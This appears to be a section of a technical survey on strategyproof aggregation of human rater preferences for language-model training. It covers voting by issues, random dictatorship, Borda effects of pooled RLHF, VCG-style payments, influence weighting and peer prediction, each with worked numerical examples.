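Voting by issues treats each query as a separate issue. A rater's reported weights determine her vote on every query, which is +1 if they favour the first response and −1 if they favour the second. For each query, the designer chooses a function $f_z$ that turns the votes into a number between −1 and 1, and the model gives the first response with probability $(1+f_z)/2$. An extra vote for a response must never make it less likely, and if all raters vote for the same response, the model must give that response. Three rules that meet these conditions are majority vote, giving each response with a probability equal to its share of the votes, and keeping a default response unless two-thirds of raters vote against it.

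Under such a rule, rater $n$'s utility is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[f_z(\text{votes})\,\langle \theta_n, \alpha_z\rangle\big],$$

and her report affects only her own votes. If she prefers the first response to a query, she wants $f_z$ to be as high as possible, and voting for that response can only raise it. If she prefers the second, voting for the second can only lower it. An honest report casts the best vote on every query at once, so no other report can give her more.

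The proof doesn't require the model to vary its features independently. In the previous section's example, three raters gave brevity and politeness weights of (1, 0.4), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0), and the model chose between $a$, which scores (1/2, 1/2) on those features, and $b$, which scores (3/4, 0). Under the median, rater 1 had to hide her liking for politeness to get $b$. If the raters vote on the two responses directly, $b$ wins by two votes to one and rater 1 can vote honestly. But the group gets a total reward of 1.125 from $b$, when $a$ would have given it 1.45, because the vote doesn't count how strongly rater 2 prefers $a$.

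The proof also assumes that a rater's total utility is the sum of their utilities from each query. That may not hold for someone who cares mainly about consistency, such as whether the model treats two political parties alike. Although no single rater can gain by lying, two raters might gain by trading votes on different queries.

### Compiling a lottery into one model

A random dictatorship draws rater $n$ with a fixed probability $\lambda_n$ and deploys the model she likes best. The developer could also draw a new rater for every query and give the response she prefers. Each response is then chosen with probability equal to its weighted share of the votes, so this is a form of voting by issues and is strategyproof. Raters don't need to know their chances of being drawn, but the developer must fix those chances before seeing any reports.

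Training thousands of personal models and picking one at random would be expensive. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that one fixed model can have the same average impact. The developer computes the impact of each rater's ideal model, averages these impacts using the probabilities $\lambda_n$, and finds the model weights that produce that average.

Suppose seven of ten raters like politeness and three dislike it. Two kinds of query are equally common, and the responses differ in politeness by 1 for one kind and by 3 for the other. Drawing a rater at random for each query gives the politer response 70% of the time for both kinds, an impact of 0.4. A single model with a politeness weight of about 0.345 gives the politer response 59% of the time when the gap is 1 and 74% when it is 3. Its impact is also 0.4, so every rater is equally well off under both methods.

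If all ten raters liked politeness, the target would lie on the boundary. No finite weight would reach it exactly, but a weight of 5 would produce the politer response more than 99% of the time.

The same step works for majority votes and every other form of voting by issues, since their impacts also lie in the zonotope. In each case the developer has to know how all raters would vote on the queries that users will send. Wojtowicz and colleagues infer these votes from each rater's weights, so the guarantee covers only preferences that the chosen features can express.

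### How much welfare a random draw can lose

Suppose ten raters vote on one kind of query. One rater prefers the first response by 1, and the other nine prefer the second by 0.1 each. The first response is better in total by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so always choosing it beats a coin toss by 0.05 in expectation. A random dictatorship that draws each rater with equal probability chooses the first response 10% of the time, so its expected total is 0.04 below that of a coin toss.

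Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that no choice of probabilities avoids such failures when welfare counts more than one rater and impacts can vary in at least two directions. For any choice of probabilities, there are preferences under which the random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible improvement.

This is consistent with the earlier guarantee that a random dictatorship among $k$ raters achieves at least $1/k$ of the best welfare, because the two results measure welfare from different zero points. The $1/k$ guarantee requires non-negative rewards, whereas utility relative to coin tosses can be negative. If each of the ten raters instead gives her less preferred response a reward of 0, the first response has a total of 1 and the second has 0.9. With the same answers from the model, the random dictatorship then gets 0.91 on average, or 91% of the best total.

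Judging a rule by its ratio to the best possible improvement over coin tosses is therefore harsh when that improvement is tiny. The unbounded loss would matter more if the minority had a lot at stake, but the ratio doesn't reflect the size of the stakes, since multiplying everyone's preferences by a thousand leaves it unchanged. Wojtowicz and colleagues also bound the absolute loss by how far raters' weights are from the average, so a random dictatorship loses little when raters nearly agree.

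### Four sets of human choices

To see how large the loss is for real preferences, Wojtowicz and colleagues used choices people made in four earlier studies. One study's dataset, Community Alignment, contains over 200,000 comparisons of language model responses by more than 3,000 annotators in five countries. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 comparisons each and described the responses by 15 features. In the other studies, people chose which of two patients should get a kidney, which recipient should get donated food, and whom to save in a trolley problem.

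They fitted separate weights to each person's choices and computed the welfare each rule would produce. The table shows the welfare that a random dictatorship with equal chances loses, as a share of the best possible improvement over coin tosses. The average majority is the average share of people on the larger side of a query.

| Choices about | Average majority | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 83% | 15.7% |
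| Language model responses | 80% | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 76% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 70.5% | 41.8% |

These losses are far below the worst case, and they grow as people disagree more. If 87% of raters favour the better response to a query, a random dictatorship picks it 87% of the time. That is 37 points better than a coin toss, out of a possible 50, so it loses 26% of the possible improvement. The figure for language model responses therefore means that about 13% of annotators favoured the worse response, with more weight given to queries where more was at stake.

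Much of this loss comes from randomising. A majority vote on each query is also strategyproof, and it would lose nothing on a query where 87% favour the better response. It would lose something only where a minority's strong preference outweighs the majority's weak one. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't include majority voting in their comparison, though it might have lost much less.

The estimated loss for trolley problems is probably too high. In a sample of 200 participants, the fitted weights predicted only 60% of held-out choices, compared with about 75% for language model responses. Errors in the weights make people look more divided than they are, which increases the apparent loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues also treat every recorded choice as honest, so their results estimate the loss from using a strategyproof rule when nobody lies, but don't show whether such a rule would make anyone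 more honest.

In the Community Alignment data, a random dictatorship, pooled training and the model with the highest total welfare each left some annotators worse off than coin tosses would have. Across the four datasets, welfare varied least between people under the random dictatorship when their choices were highly consistent.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also computed models that guarantee everyone a minimum utility. Such a model gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. That probably gives raters a reason to exaggerate how badly they would do, as they can under MaxMin-RLHF.

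### Is pooled training already strategyproof?

Pooled training amounts to a Borda count, so raters may gain by lying, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Distributional Preference Learning*. But Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training can be strategyproof. Both claims are correct under their different assumptions about how the developer uses the fitted rewards.

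Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of the Borda result. Suppose raters compare all pairs of responses equally often and each response gets its own reward. Training changes the reward $r(y)$ until the loss stops falling, which happens when

$$\sum_{y' \ne y} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) = \sum_{y' \ne y} P(y \succ y')$$

for every response $y$. The right-hand side adds up the shares of raters who prefer $y$ to each of its rivals, which is its Borda score up to a constant factor. The left-hand side is the same sum as predicted by the reward model, and it is higher for responses with higher rewards. The rewards must therefore rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

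Suppose two raters rank four responses in the order A, B, C, D, and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. A response gets one point each time a rater prefers it to another response. The third rater can lie by ranking A last.

| Response | Points, all honest | Points, third rater lies | Share of answers, all honest | Share of answers, third rater lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 44% | 33% |
| B | 7 | 7 | 39% | 39% |
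| C | 3 | 4 | 17% | 22% |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0% | 6% |

If the developer trains the model to give the response with the highest reward, A wins by 8 points to 7 when the raters label honestly. The third rater's lie lowers A's score by two points, so her favourite, B, wins by 7 to 6.

The last two columns show what happens if the model samples its answers instead. Users ask it to choose between two of the four responses, with all six pairs equally common, and it gives $y$ rather than $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$. By the equation above, each response's share of the answers equals its share of the 18 points. The lie moves answers from A to C and D, which the third rater likes less than A, and leaves B's share unchanged. If she values B at 1, A at 0.9, C at 0.1 and D at 0, her average utility falls from 0.81 to 0.71.

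Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when training and deployment use the same mix of queries, the pooled model is exactly as good for every rater as a procedure that answers each query by drawing a random labeller and copying that person's label. This holds for any set of features. If raters always label the response they prefer, the procedure is a form of voting by issues, so nobody gains by lying. If each rater also labels the same share of every kind of query, the procedure is a random dictatorship.

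Sampling has to follow the fitted rewards exactly, which under the usual drift penalty means $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that gives both responses equally often. A smaller $\beta$ makes the model concentrate on the response with the highest reward. Suppose the model can give any of the four responses, starts with equal probabilities and has $\beta = 0.1$. Honest labels then make it give A 99.9% of the time, and the third rater's lie makes it give B about 99% of the time, so the rater again gains by lying even though the model still samples.

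The match between training and deployment queries is just as important. Suppose raters label all six pairs, but users only ever ask the model to choose between A and B. With honest labels, the model gives B a third of the time. If the third rater ranks A last, the reward model lowers A's reward to fit her false labels comparing A with C and D, and the model gives B 61% of the time. Her false labels no longer hurt her, because users never ask about C or D.

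### Why noisy raters still exaggerate

Even with matching queries and $\beta = 1$, a rater can gain by misreporting if her honest labels are noisy. Suppose she is one of ten raters and prefers one of two responses by a reward gap of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she honestly labels it as better 73% of the time. The trained model in effect copies a random rater's label, so if she always labels her preferred response as better, its probability rises by 2.7 percentage points.

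Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater always gains a little more by exaggerating her weights further, so she has no best report. Once her labels are completely consistent, she cannot exaggerate any more. If every rater reaches this point, pooled training produces the same welfare as a random dictatorship. Raters who are already decisive on every query gain little by exaggerating, because the remaining difference shrinks exponentially as their labels become more consistent.

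This exaggeration is harmful because it removes some information that noisy labels carry about strength of preference. Suppose one rater prefers the first response by 3, and two others prefer the second by 0.2 each. The first response is clearly better in total. With honest noisy labels, the model gives the first response 62% of the time, but only 33% of the time if all three raters label with full certainty.

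How much raters could gain this way depends on how inconsistent they are. In the kidney study, people who saw the same question again chose differently 6.9% of the time. Most choices in that study were close to deterministic, but raters may well be less consistent when asked which of two polite answers is better.

### Other voting rules

Several researchers have proposed replacing the Borda count with rules that follow majorities more closely. One is the maximal lottery, which gives each response a probability of being chosen. If a random rater compares a response drawn from the maximal lottery with one drawn from any other lottery, the rater is at least as likely to prefer the first as the second. If one response beats every other in majority votes, the maximal lottery always picks it.

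Nash learning from human feedback, a training method, aims at the same target by making a model compete against other versions of itself. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that the method's solution is a maximal lottery, even if indifferent raters pick at random. Halpern and colleagues report that, if labels are honest, maximal lotteries have essentially the best worst-case welfare guarantee of any rule that uses only anonymous comparisons.

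Maximal lotteries aren't strategyproof. Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, so the maximal lottery picks each response with probability 1/3. If the first rater swaps A and B on her ballot, B beats both of the others and the lottery always picks it. If she values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, her expected utility rises from about 0.63 to 0.9.

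The first rater's gain may depend on her liking B almost as much as A. In *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022) use a test that ignores how strongly a rater prefers one response to another. She prefers one lottery to another if it is more likely to give her the better response. Under this test the first rater gains nothing, because B is as likely to be better than a random draw from the three as it is to be worse. But Brandt and colleagues prove that with four or more responses, every rule that picks a response that beats all others whenever one exists can still be manipulated.

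That theorem also applies to the method Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) propose in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. The method adds the smallest correction to each response's linear reward that makes the final ranking respect unanimous preferences, and majority preferences as far as cycles allow. A response that a majority prefers to each alternative always comes first, so a developer who trains for the top response gives raters a reason to lie. Nasipuri and colleagues don't consider strategic raters.

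A random dictatorship over complete responses would be strategyproof, but *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* points out that a developer can't compute it from pooled comparisons. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Raters split evenly on every pair, and a random dictatorship picks A and C half the time each. If half the raters instead rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, they still split evenly on every pair, but a random dictatorship should pick B and C half the time each. The version by Wojtowicz and colleagues avoids this problem because each query has only two responses. A language model that generates text has far more possible responses, so a developer would have to ask raters for their favourites or fit a separate reward model to each rater.

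*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes a rule that needs only comparisons and satisfies the paper's axiom limiting what a group can gain by manipulation. Borda and maximal lotteries violate that axiom because, when there are two responses, a group with 51% of raters can get its favourite every time. But the proposed rule isn't strategyproof either, since an individual rater can still gain by lying.

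## Can payments or influence make truthful reports pay?

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is the standard way to charge evaluators so that reporting honestly is in their interest. The developer picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each evaluator for the loss that its presence causes the others. In a single-item auction, the winner deprives the runner-up of the item, so the winner pays the runner-up's bid.

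In the example of the two raters who disagreed about brevity and politeness, rater 1 gets 1/2 from response $a$ and 3/4 from response $b$, while rater 2 gets 1/2 from $a$ and nothing from $b$. If both are honest, the developer trains for $a$. Rater 1 pays nothing, because the developer would have trained for $a$ without her. Rater 2 pays 1/4, because without him the developer would have trained for $b$, which is worth 1/4 more to rater 1. If rater 1 pretends to dislike politeness, the developer trains for $b$ and rater 2 loses 1/2. Rater 1 must then pay that 1/2, but she gains only 1/4 from the change.

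### Charging for drift as well

Ordinary VCG has no place for a drift penalty, so Sun and colleagues extend it. Write $V_i(\pi) = w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_i(y)]$ for the total value that group $i$'s members get from policy $\pi$. Without group $i$, the training objective would be

$$A_{-i}(\pi) = \sum_{j\neq i} V_j(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If $\pi^*$ is the policy trained on everyone's reports, group $i$ pays

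$$p_i = \max_{\pi} A_{-i}(\pi) - A_{-i}(\pi^*).$$

Economists call this an affine maximiser payment. It treats the drift penalty like one more participant whom a group can harm.

The proof that honesty is best takes a few lines. After paying, group $i$ is left with

$$V_i(\pi^*) + A_{-i}(\pi^*) - \max_{\pi} A_{-i}(\pi).$$

The last term depends only on the other groups' reports, so group $i$ can't change it. The other two terms add up to the training objective computed with group $i$'s true rewards. If the group reports honestly, the developer trains the policy that maximises this sum, so no other report can make it higher. The same argument applies to reported group sizes, so a group no longer gains by claiming members it doesn't have. An honest group also does at least as well as if it had stayed out and used the resulting model for free.

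In the earlier example with two groups and two responses, group 1 could raise its utility by reporting (1, 0) instead of its true rewards of (1, 0.5). With the charge, the same misreport lowers its utility.

| Group 1 reports | Its value from the model | Group 2's loss | Drift penalty saved | Charge | Left after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| honestly | 0.677 | 0.149 | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.627 |
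| (1, 0) | 0.799 | 0.345 | 0.110 | 0.234 | 0.565 |

Without group 1, the model would give the first response only 17% of the time. Group 1's honest report raises this to 35%, which hurts group 2 but keeps the model closer to its starting point. Group 1 pays the harm to group 2 minus the benefit of staying closer. If it lied, it would gain another 0.122 in value but pay another 0.184.

Group 2 pays 0.154 when both groups are honest, so the provider collects about 0.20 in total. This amount does not depend on the cost of training. If both groups had rewards of (1, 0), each would pay only 0.036, because each pushes the model further from its starting point than the other group alone would have wanted.

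### Can the provider charge something else?

A provider who wants to recover its costs has little freedom in setting payments. Sun and colleagues prove that, under a KL penalty, any other payments that make honesty best must equal these plus an amount that the group's own report cannot affect. The difficult part of the proof is that group sizes are whole numbers, so the possible reports fall into separate sets, one for each size, and the fee might differ between sets. The proof rules this out by considering a group that gives every response the same score. Such a group has no effect on training, whatever size it claims, so its report connects the sets.

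A flat fee is therefore allowed, but it can deter honest groups from taking part. Suppose the starting model almost never gives the one response a group likes, and every other group wants the opposite response. The group gets almost nothing from the trained model, so even a small fee would leave it worse off than not taking part. If the provider must never pay a group and never leave an honest group with a loss, its charges can't be lower than the affine maximiser payment, and in some cases they can't be noticeably higher.

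### Errors and extra training runs

To work out what a group owes, the provider needs to know how well the others would have done without it, which takes one extra training run per group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can use whichever intermediate model saved during the main run has the highest $A_{-i}$. This needs no extra training and never produces a negative charge, but the saved models depend on group $i$'s report, so the group could in principle manipulate them. Alternatively, the provider can train without group $i$ but stop early. The group can't influence that run, so honesty remains best, but the unfinished model may serve the others worse than the main run's final model does. The charge is then negative, and the provider has to pay the group.

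The provider may also work with slightly inaccurate reward models. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every response, a group with $w_i$ members can gain at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ by lying. For ten members and an error of 0.01, the limit is 0.2, while the group's value from the model could be as high as 10. A reward model that is accurate on ordinary text may not meet this condition, because it may be far off on strange text.

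Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*. VCG guarantees honesty only if the developer finds the exact optimum, and nobody can do that for a language model. The proof above suggests that this matters less than it might seem. A group's payoff after payments is the training objective, evaluated with its true rewards, minus a constant. A lie can therefore help the group only if it leads training to a better policy by that objective than honesty would, and the gain can't exceed the amount by which training on its honest report falls short of the optimum. If the other groups are honest, such a lie also improves the result by the developer's own standard.

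### The payments in the experiments

Sun and colleagues also computed the charges for their Llama-2 models and their simulated games. In the game where the helpfulness group could nearly quadruple its value by exaggerating its size, the charge is larger than the gain.

| Members claimed | Value | Charge | Left after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 |
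| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 |

Honesty was among the best strategies in every game. This was expected, because the provider chose the best model from a limited set of hybrids, and the proof holds for any such set whose contents don't depend on the reports. The games had no real participants, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show whether people would respond to the charges.

In another simulation, with five groups and ten responses, the payments only weakly deterred small lies. One group moved a little of its reported score from its least favourite response to its favourite. When it made this lie ten times larger, its gain in value grew about eightfold, but its net loss after the payment grew about 77-fold. A group with another reason to distort its report, such as hiding its preferences from a competitor, can therefore tell a very small lie while losing almost nothing.

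### Who pays whom

In Sun and colleagues' setting, groups pay the provider for a share in a model. Advertising is an even more natural market for such influence. Soumalias and colleagues designed *Mosaic*, an auction in which advertisers pay a platform to influence its answer to a user's question. If a user asks how to learn an instrument online, a music school and an instrument shop might both want a mention. The platform generates a list of candidate replies, and each advertiser reports how much it values each one. The platform then draws a reply at random, favouring those with high total reported value and those that an ordinary assistant would be likely to give.

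For a fixed list of candidates, this lottery solves the penalised problem exactly, so with the right charges, truthful reporting is an advertiser's best strategy however short the list is. The auction also requires no fine-tuning. An advertiser can pay more than the reply was worth to it, although advertisers gained on average in the experiments. Users don't submit reports or receive payments. Only the drift penalty protects their interests, and the platform decides how large it is.

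*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) proposed selling influence over text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Soumalias and colleagues point out that an advertiser might pay for a whole sentence leading up to its name and then lose the bid for the name. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) covers auctions for generated images instead of text.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose charging the raters. Each rater reports how the model should divide its probability among the possible answers, and she wants the combined division to be close to her own. Suppose one rater favours 60–40 between two answers and all the others favour 20–80. One rule they consider takes the lowest probability that any rater gives each answer and rescales the results to add up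 to 1, which gives 33–67. If the first rater instead reports 87–13, the result is about 60–40, which is what she wanted. To prevent this, they choose the division with the smallest total distance from the raters' reports, and charge each rater for how much her report increases the others' total distance from the chosen division. They suggest that a government could collect the charge as a tax, or that an AI company could impose it as a negative payment, but their experiments don't test the charges.

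*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) instead considers payments to the people who report. Its main example is a grid operator that pays households to shift their electricity use. Suppose the operator needs 10 units, which one household can supply at a cost of 1 each and another at a cost of 2 each. The cheaper household supplies all 10 and receives 20, which is what it would have cost the other household to supply them, so it gains nothing by overstating its own cost. To calculate this payment, the operator has to compare the chosen plan with the cheapest plan that leaves the household out. The paper's printed formula minimises over all feasible plans, which would make every payment zero or negative.

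Households can't easily state their costs, so the operator asks them to compare pairs of plans and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the answers, much as a developer fits a reward model. With $K$ comparisons per household and $d$ features, a household can gain at most about

$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{K}}$$

by lying, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to constants and logarithmic factors. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. This guarantee covers any pattern of answers, including flipping a few chosen labels, which Kleine Buening and colleagues had to exclude for their median method. And because the operator minimises the total cost directly, no welfare is lost to a median.

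The method assumes that the operator knows how noisy each household's choices are, because comparisons reveal costs only relative to that noise. If one household chooses twice as consistently as another with the same costs, its fitted costs are twice as large. A developer who wanted to charge raters based on their comparisons would face the same problem and would need some other way to convert a reward gap into money.

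### Raters who expect to be paid

Few people would pay to label data, so a developer could pay each rater a fixed fee and deduct her charge from it. The fixed fee wouldn't affect her incentives. With a fee of $50 and a charge of $3, she would take home $47.

This works for raters who want to steer the model, but it gives those who only want their pay a reason to click at random. The charge is never negative, and it is zero for a rater who appears to value all responses equally. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who clicks at random will appear to do so, given enough labels. The idle rater therefore keeps her $50, while the careful rater loses $3 for influencing the result. The idle rater is in a sense being honest, because she doesn't care what the model does, but the developer wanted her judgement of the responses. Getting that judgement requires a separate payment for effort.

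*VickreyFeedback* (Zhang et al., 2024) treats the collection of preference data as a procurement auction, with the developer as the buyer. The auction is meant to make suppliers bid truthfully, which helps the developer avoid overpaying but doesn't stop a supplier from slanting the labels.

### Money and the worst-off

VCG measures how much people care by what they would pay. Suppose group 1 in the two-response example is rich and would pay 10 and 5 for the two responses instead of 1 and 0.5. If the provider accepts these figures, the model gives group 1's favourite more than 99.9% of the time, and group 1 pays only about 0.89.

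Normalising the scores, as Sun and colleagues require, would prevent this, but their proof then holds only if a unit of reward is worth the same amount of money to every group. In the example, group 1 gains 0.122 units of reward by lying and pays 0.184 in money. If it values a unit of reward at more than about 1.5 units of money, it benefits from lying again. A provider can therefore let wealth buy influence, or it can normalise the scores and give wealthy groups a reason to lie. It can mostly avoid this problem if it charges a company's departments from comparable budgets, but not if it charges the general public.

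Payments also can't rescue every training goal. The proof needs an objective that is a sum, so that what a group keeps can equal the objective itself. Sun and colleagues note that their payments don't fit MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the utility of the worst-off. A small example shows that no other payments would work either. Suppose rater 2 gets 1 from response $a$ and 0.5 from $b$, and rater 1 may be one of two types:

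| Rater 1's type | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ | Response that is best for the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to please | 0.2 | 0.4 | $b$ |
| Easy to please | 0.6 | 1.0 | $a$ |

Both types prefer $b$, but only the hard-to-please type gets it. To stop the easy-to-please type from posing as the other, the developer has to charge at least 0.4 more for $b$ than for $a$. But the hard-to-please type gains only 0.2 from $b$, so at that price he would pose as easy to please. No price makes both types report truthfully, so a developer who wants to protect the worst-off has to accept some misreporting or find another way to check what people say.

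### Influence instead of money

In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) object that charging raters involves complicated billing. They propose rewarding honest raters with more weight in later rounds of training.

In each round, every rater reports the probability that one response is better than another, for each of $m$ pairs. The developer trains on the weighted average of the reports, deploys the model, and later learns from customers which response was really better. Let $q_{ij}$ be rater $i$'s report on pair $j$, and let $o_j$ be 1 if the first response turned out better and 0 otherwise. The developer then updates each rater's weight:

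$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i\Big(1 - \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(q_{ij}-o_j)^2\Big).$$

Suppose a rater believes that the first response is better with probability $p$ and reports $q$. Her expected squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is smallest when she reports $p$. If $p$ is 0.7, her expected error is 0.21 when she reports 0.7 and 0.30 when she reports 1. With five raters and 100 rounds, $\alpha$ is about 0.12 under Hao and Duan's formula. An honest rater would then finish with about three times the weight of a rater with the same beliefs who always reports 1.

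Hao and Duan also compare the developer's error with that of the single most accurate rater, whom nobody can identify in advance. Over $T$ rounds with $N$ raters, the developer's total squared error exceeds that rater's by at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

The average excess per round therefore shrinks to zero over time, which a plain average or a median can't guarantee, but the limit on it shrinks slowly. For five raters and 100 rounds, the limit is 0.27 per round, which is useless because always reporting 0.5 gives an error of only 0.25. After 10,000 rounds it is 0.027, but that would take almost 200 years with the weekly rounds Hao and Duan mention. Their simulation converges much faster than the limit requires, though it uses randomly generated preferences and outcomes.

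Hao and Duan say that the median is not truthful in this setting, where raters want influence for its own sake. Under a median, a rater gets influence by being the one whose report is chosen, so they all try to report the same number. This is consistent with the earlier results, in which the median removes the incentive to lie for raters who care about the result.

### What influence fails to buy

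A rater's influence depends on her share of the total weight, but Hao and Duan prove only that honesty maximises her weight. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) explains that, under updates of this kind, honest reporting maximises a rater's weight but not her expected share. Suppose a rater believes the first response is better with probability 0.7, and her only rival has equal weight and reports 1. If the first response turns out worse, the rival loses weight, so each unit of weight the rater keeps is a larger share of the total. She therefore does slightly better by reporting a little below 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.12$ her best report is about 0.69, so the distortion is small, but it grows with $\alpha$.

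Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, had already found an update that avoids this. Let the weights add up to 1, let $\ell_i$ be rater $i$'s squared error, and let $\bar\ell$ be the weighted average error. The update is

$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i\big(1 - \eta(\ell_i - \bar\ell)\big).$$

The new weights still add up to 1, so a rater's weight is also her share. Her new share falls linearly as her own error rises, so she maximises its expected value by minimising her expected error. Honesty is therefore best for a rater who looks only one round ahead. For raters who plan further ahead, Freeman and colleagues found a truthful method whose excess error shrank in experiments, but they did not prove that it always would. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) addresses that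 case with a proof that assumes raters' beliefs don't depend on earlier rounds. That assumption is doubtful in training, because previous rounds shape the model that produces each round's responses.

None of these updates deals with raters who want influence so that they can slant the result. Suppose a rater has earned 40% of the total weight and cares about one of the 50 pairs in a round. She believes 0.6 but reports 1, which raises the combined probability by 0.16. Her expected error on that pair also rises by 0.16, but after this is averaged over 50 pairs and multiplied by an $\alpha$ of 0.12, she loses only about 0.04% of her weight. In the last round she loses nothing by misreporting. A company could label honestly for months and then slant the few comparisons that mention its products.

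The updates also need an outcome to check reports against. Customers' choices can provide one, but then the scheme rewards raters for predicting those choices. A rater who thinks an assistant should correct people bluntly, but expects 80% of customers to prefer flattery, gets the most weight by reporting a 0.8 probability that flattery is better.

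## How can honest judgements be rewarded when the right answer is unknown?

A developer can check raters against customers' choices, but many judgements have no such check. For example, no later event will show whether a reply to a grieving user was tactful. In these cases, the developer can only compare raters with one another. The obvious scheme, called output agreement, pays a rater whenever her answer matches a colleague's.

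Output agreement, which rewards raters for matching each other, can reward a rater who doesn't read the responses more than one who judges them honestly. Suppose raters mark responses as acceptable or unacceptable. Half the responses are good, and 85% of raters accept them. The other half are poor, and 45% of raters still accept them. If a rater finds a response unacceptable, it is probably poor, but a colleague will still accept it with probability 54%, so she is more likely to match him by saying "acceptable". Two honest raters match on 62.5% of responses, while a rater who accepts everything without reading matches an honest colleague on 65%.

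It works only if a rater, whatever her opinion, thinks a colleague is more likely to share that opinion than to hold any other. This condition fails whenever one answer is popular enough.

### Paying for a better prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; journal version 2005) introduced peer prediction and is the source of the probabilities in this example. The method treats each report as a prediction of what someone else will report. If a rater says "unacceptable", the developer predicts a 54% chance that her colleague says "acceptable". If she says "acceptable", the developer predicts 71%. The developer pays her according to how accurate the prediction turns out to be.

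To do this, the developer needs a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster the highest expected score for stating her true probabilities. One such rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Write $s$ for the rater's true judgement, $x$ for her report, $r$ for her colleague's report and $R(r \mid x)$ for the score. Her expected score is

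$$\sum_r \Pr(r \mid s)\, R(r \mid x).$$

If the colleague is honest, $\Pr(r \mid s)$ is the prediction that the developer will make after an honest report. A proper scoring rule gives the highest expected score when the prediction matches the true probabilities, so the rater does best by reporting $x = s$. In the example, a rater who dislikes a response expects a log score of −0.69 if she says so and −0.75 if she says "acceptable". Honest reporting is an equilibrium here but is not strategyproof, because the argument assumes an honest colleague.

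*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) describes the scheme as having each rater bet on a colleague's report. The rater gives her opinion, and the developer places the bet that someone with that opinion would want, so she doesn't have to work out any odds.

### The plumber example

With only two possible answers, the scheme reduces to two prices. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) illustrates this with Alice, who hires a plumber. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of their customers and bad ones 15%. Alice thinks her plumber is good with probability 0.8, so before he starts she expects good service with probability 0.75.

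After good service, she believes with probability 0.96 that he is good and with probability 0.87 that another customer will be happy. After bad service, those probabilities are 0.32 and 0.39. A review site pays her $1.54 if she and another customer both report good service, $2.62 if both report bad service, and nothing if their reports differ.

| Alice's experience | Chance that another customer is happy | Expected pay for reporting good service | Expected pay for reporting bad service |
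|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 87% | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad | 39% | $0.60 | $1.60 |

Either way, she earns $1 more on average by telling the truth. Write $q_1$ for the 0.87 and $q_0$ for the 0.39. The prices that produce a gap of exactly $1 are

$$\frac{2 - q_1 - q_0}{q_1 - q_0} \ \text{ for matching on good service}, \qquad \frac{q_1 + q_0}{q_1 - q_0} \ \text{ for matching on bad service}.$$

Raters earn more per match for the rarer opinion, which makes up for the lower chance of finding someone who shares it. Both prices rise as $q_1$ and $q_0$ get closer, because Alice's experience is then weak evidence of anyone else's. For the acceptable and unacceptable responses, where raters disagree much more, the same $1 gap would require prices of about $4.28 and $7.09.

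The payments also give Alice a reason to look at the work. A customer who hasn't looked can report good service and expect $1.16, while one who looks and reports honestly expects $1.41, so looking is worth 25 cents. If it costs her 50 cents of effort, the site has to more than double both prices, which preserves the incentive to be honest. Miller and colleagues prove that a large enough multiple always exists, provided the other raters make the effort too. This condition is needed because customers who all report good service without looking would collect $1.54 each.

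### When raters and payer believe different things

The site's prices depend on the 0.8, 0.9 and 0.15, so Alice has to roughly agree with those numbers. She does best by reporting good service if she thinks another customer is happy with probability above 0.63, the midpoint of 0.87 and 0.39, and by reporting bad service otherwise. Honest reporting is therefore her best choice as long as her initial confidence in the plumber was between about 23% and 94%.

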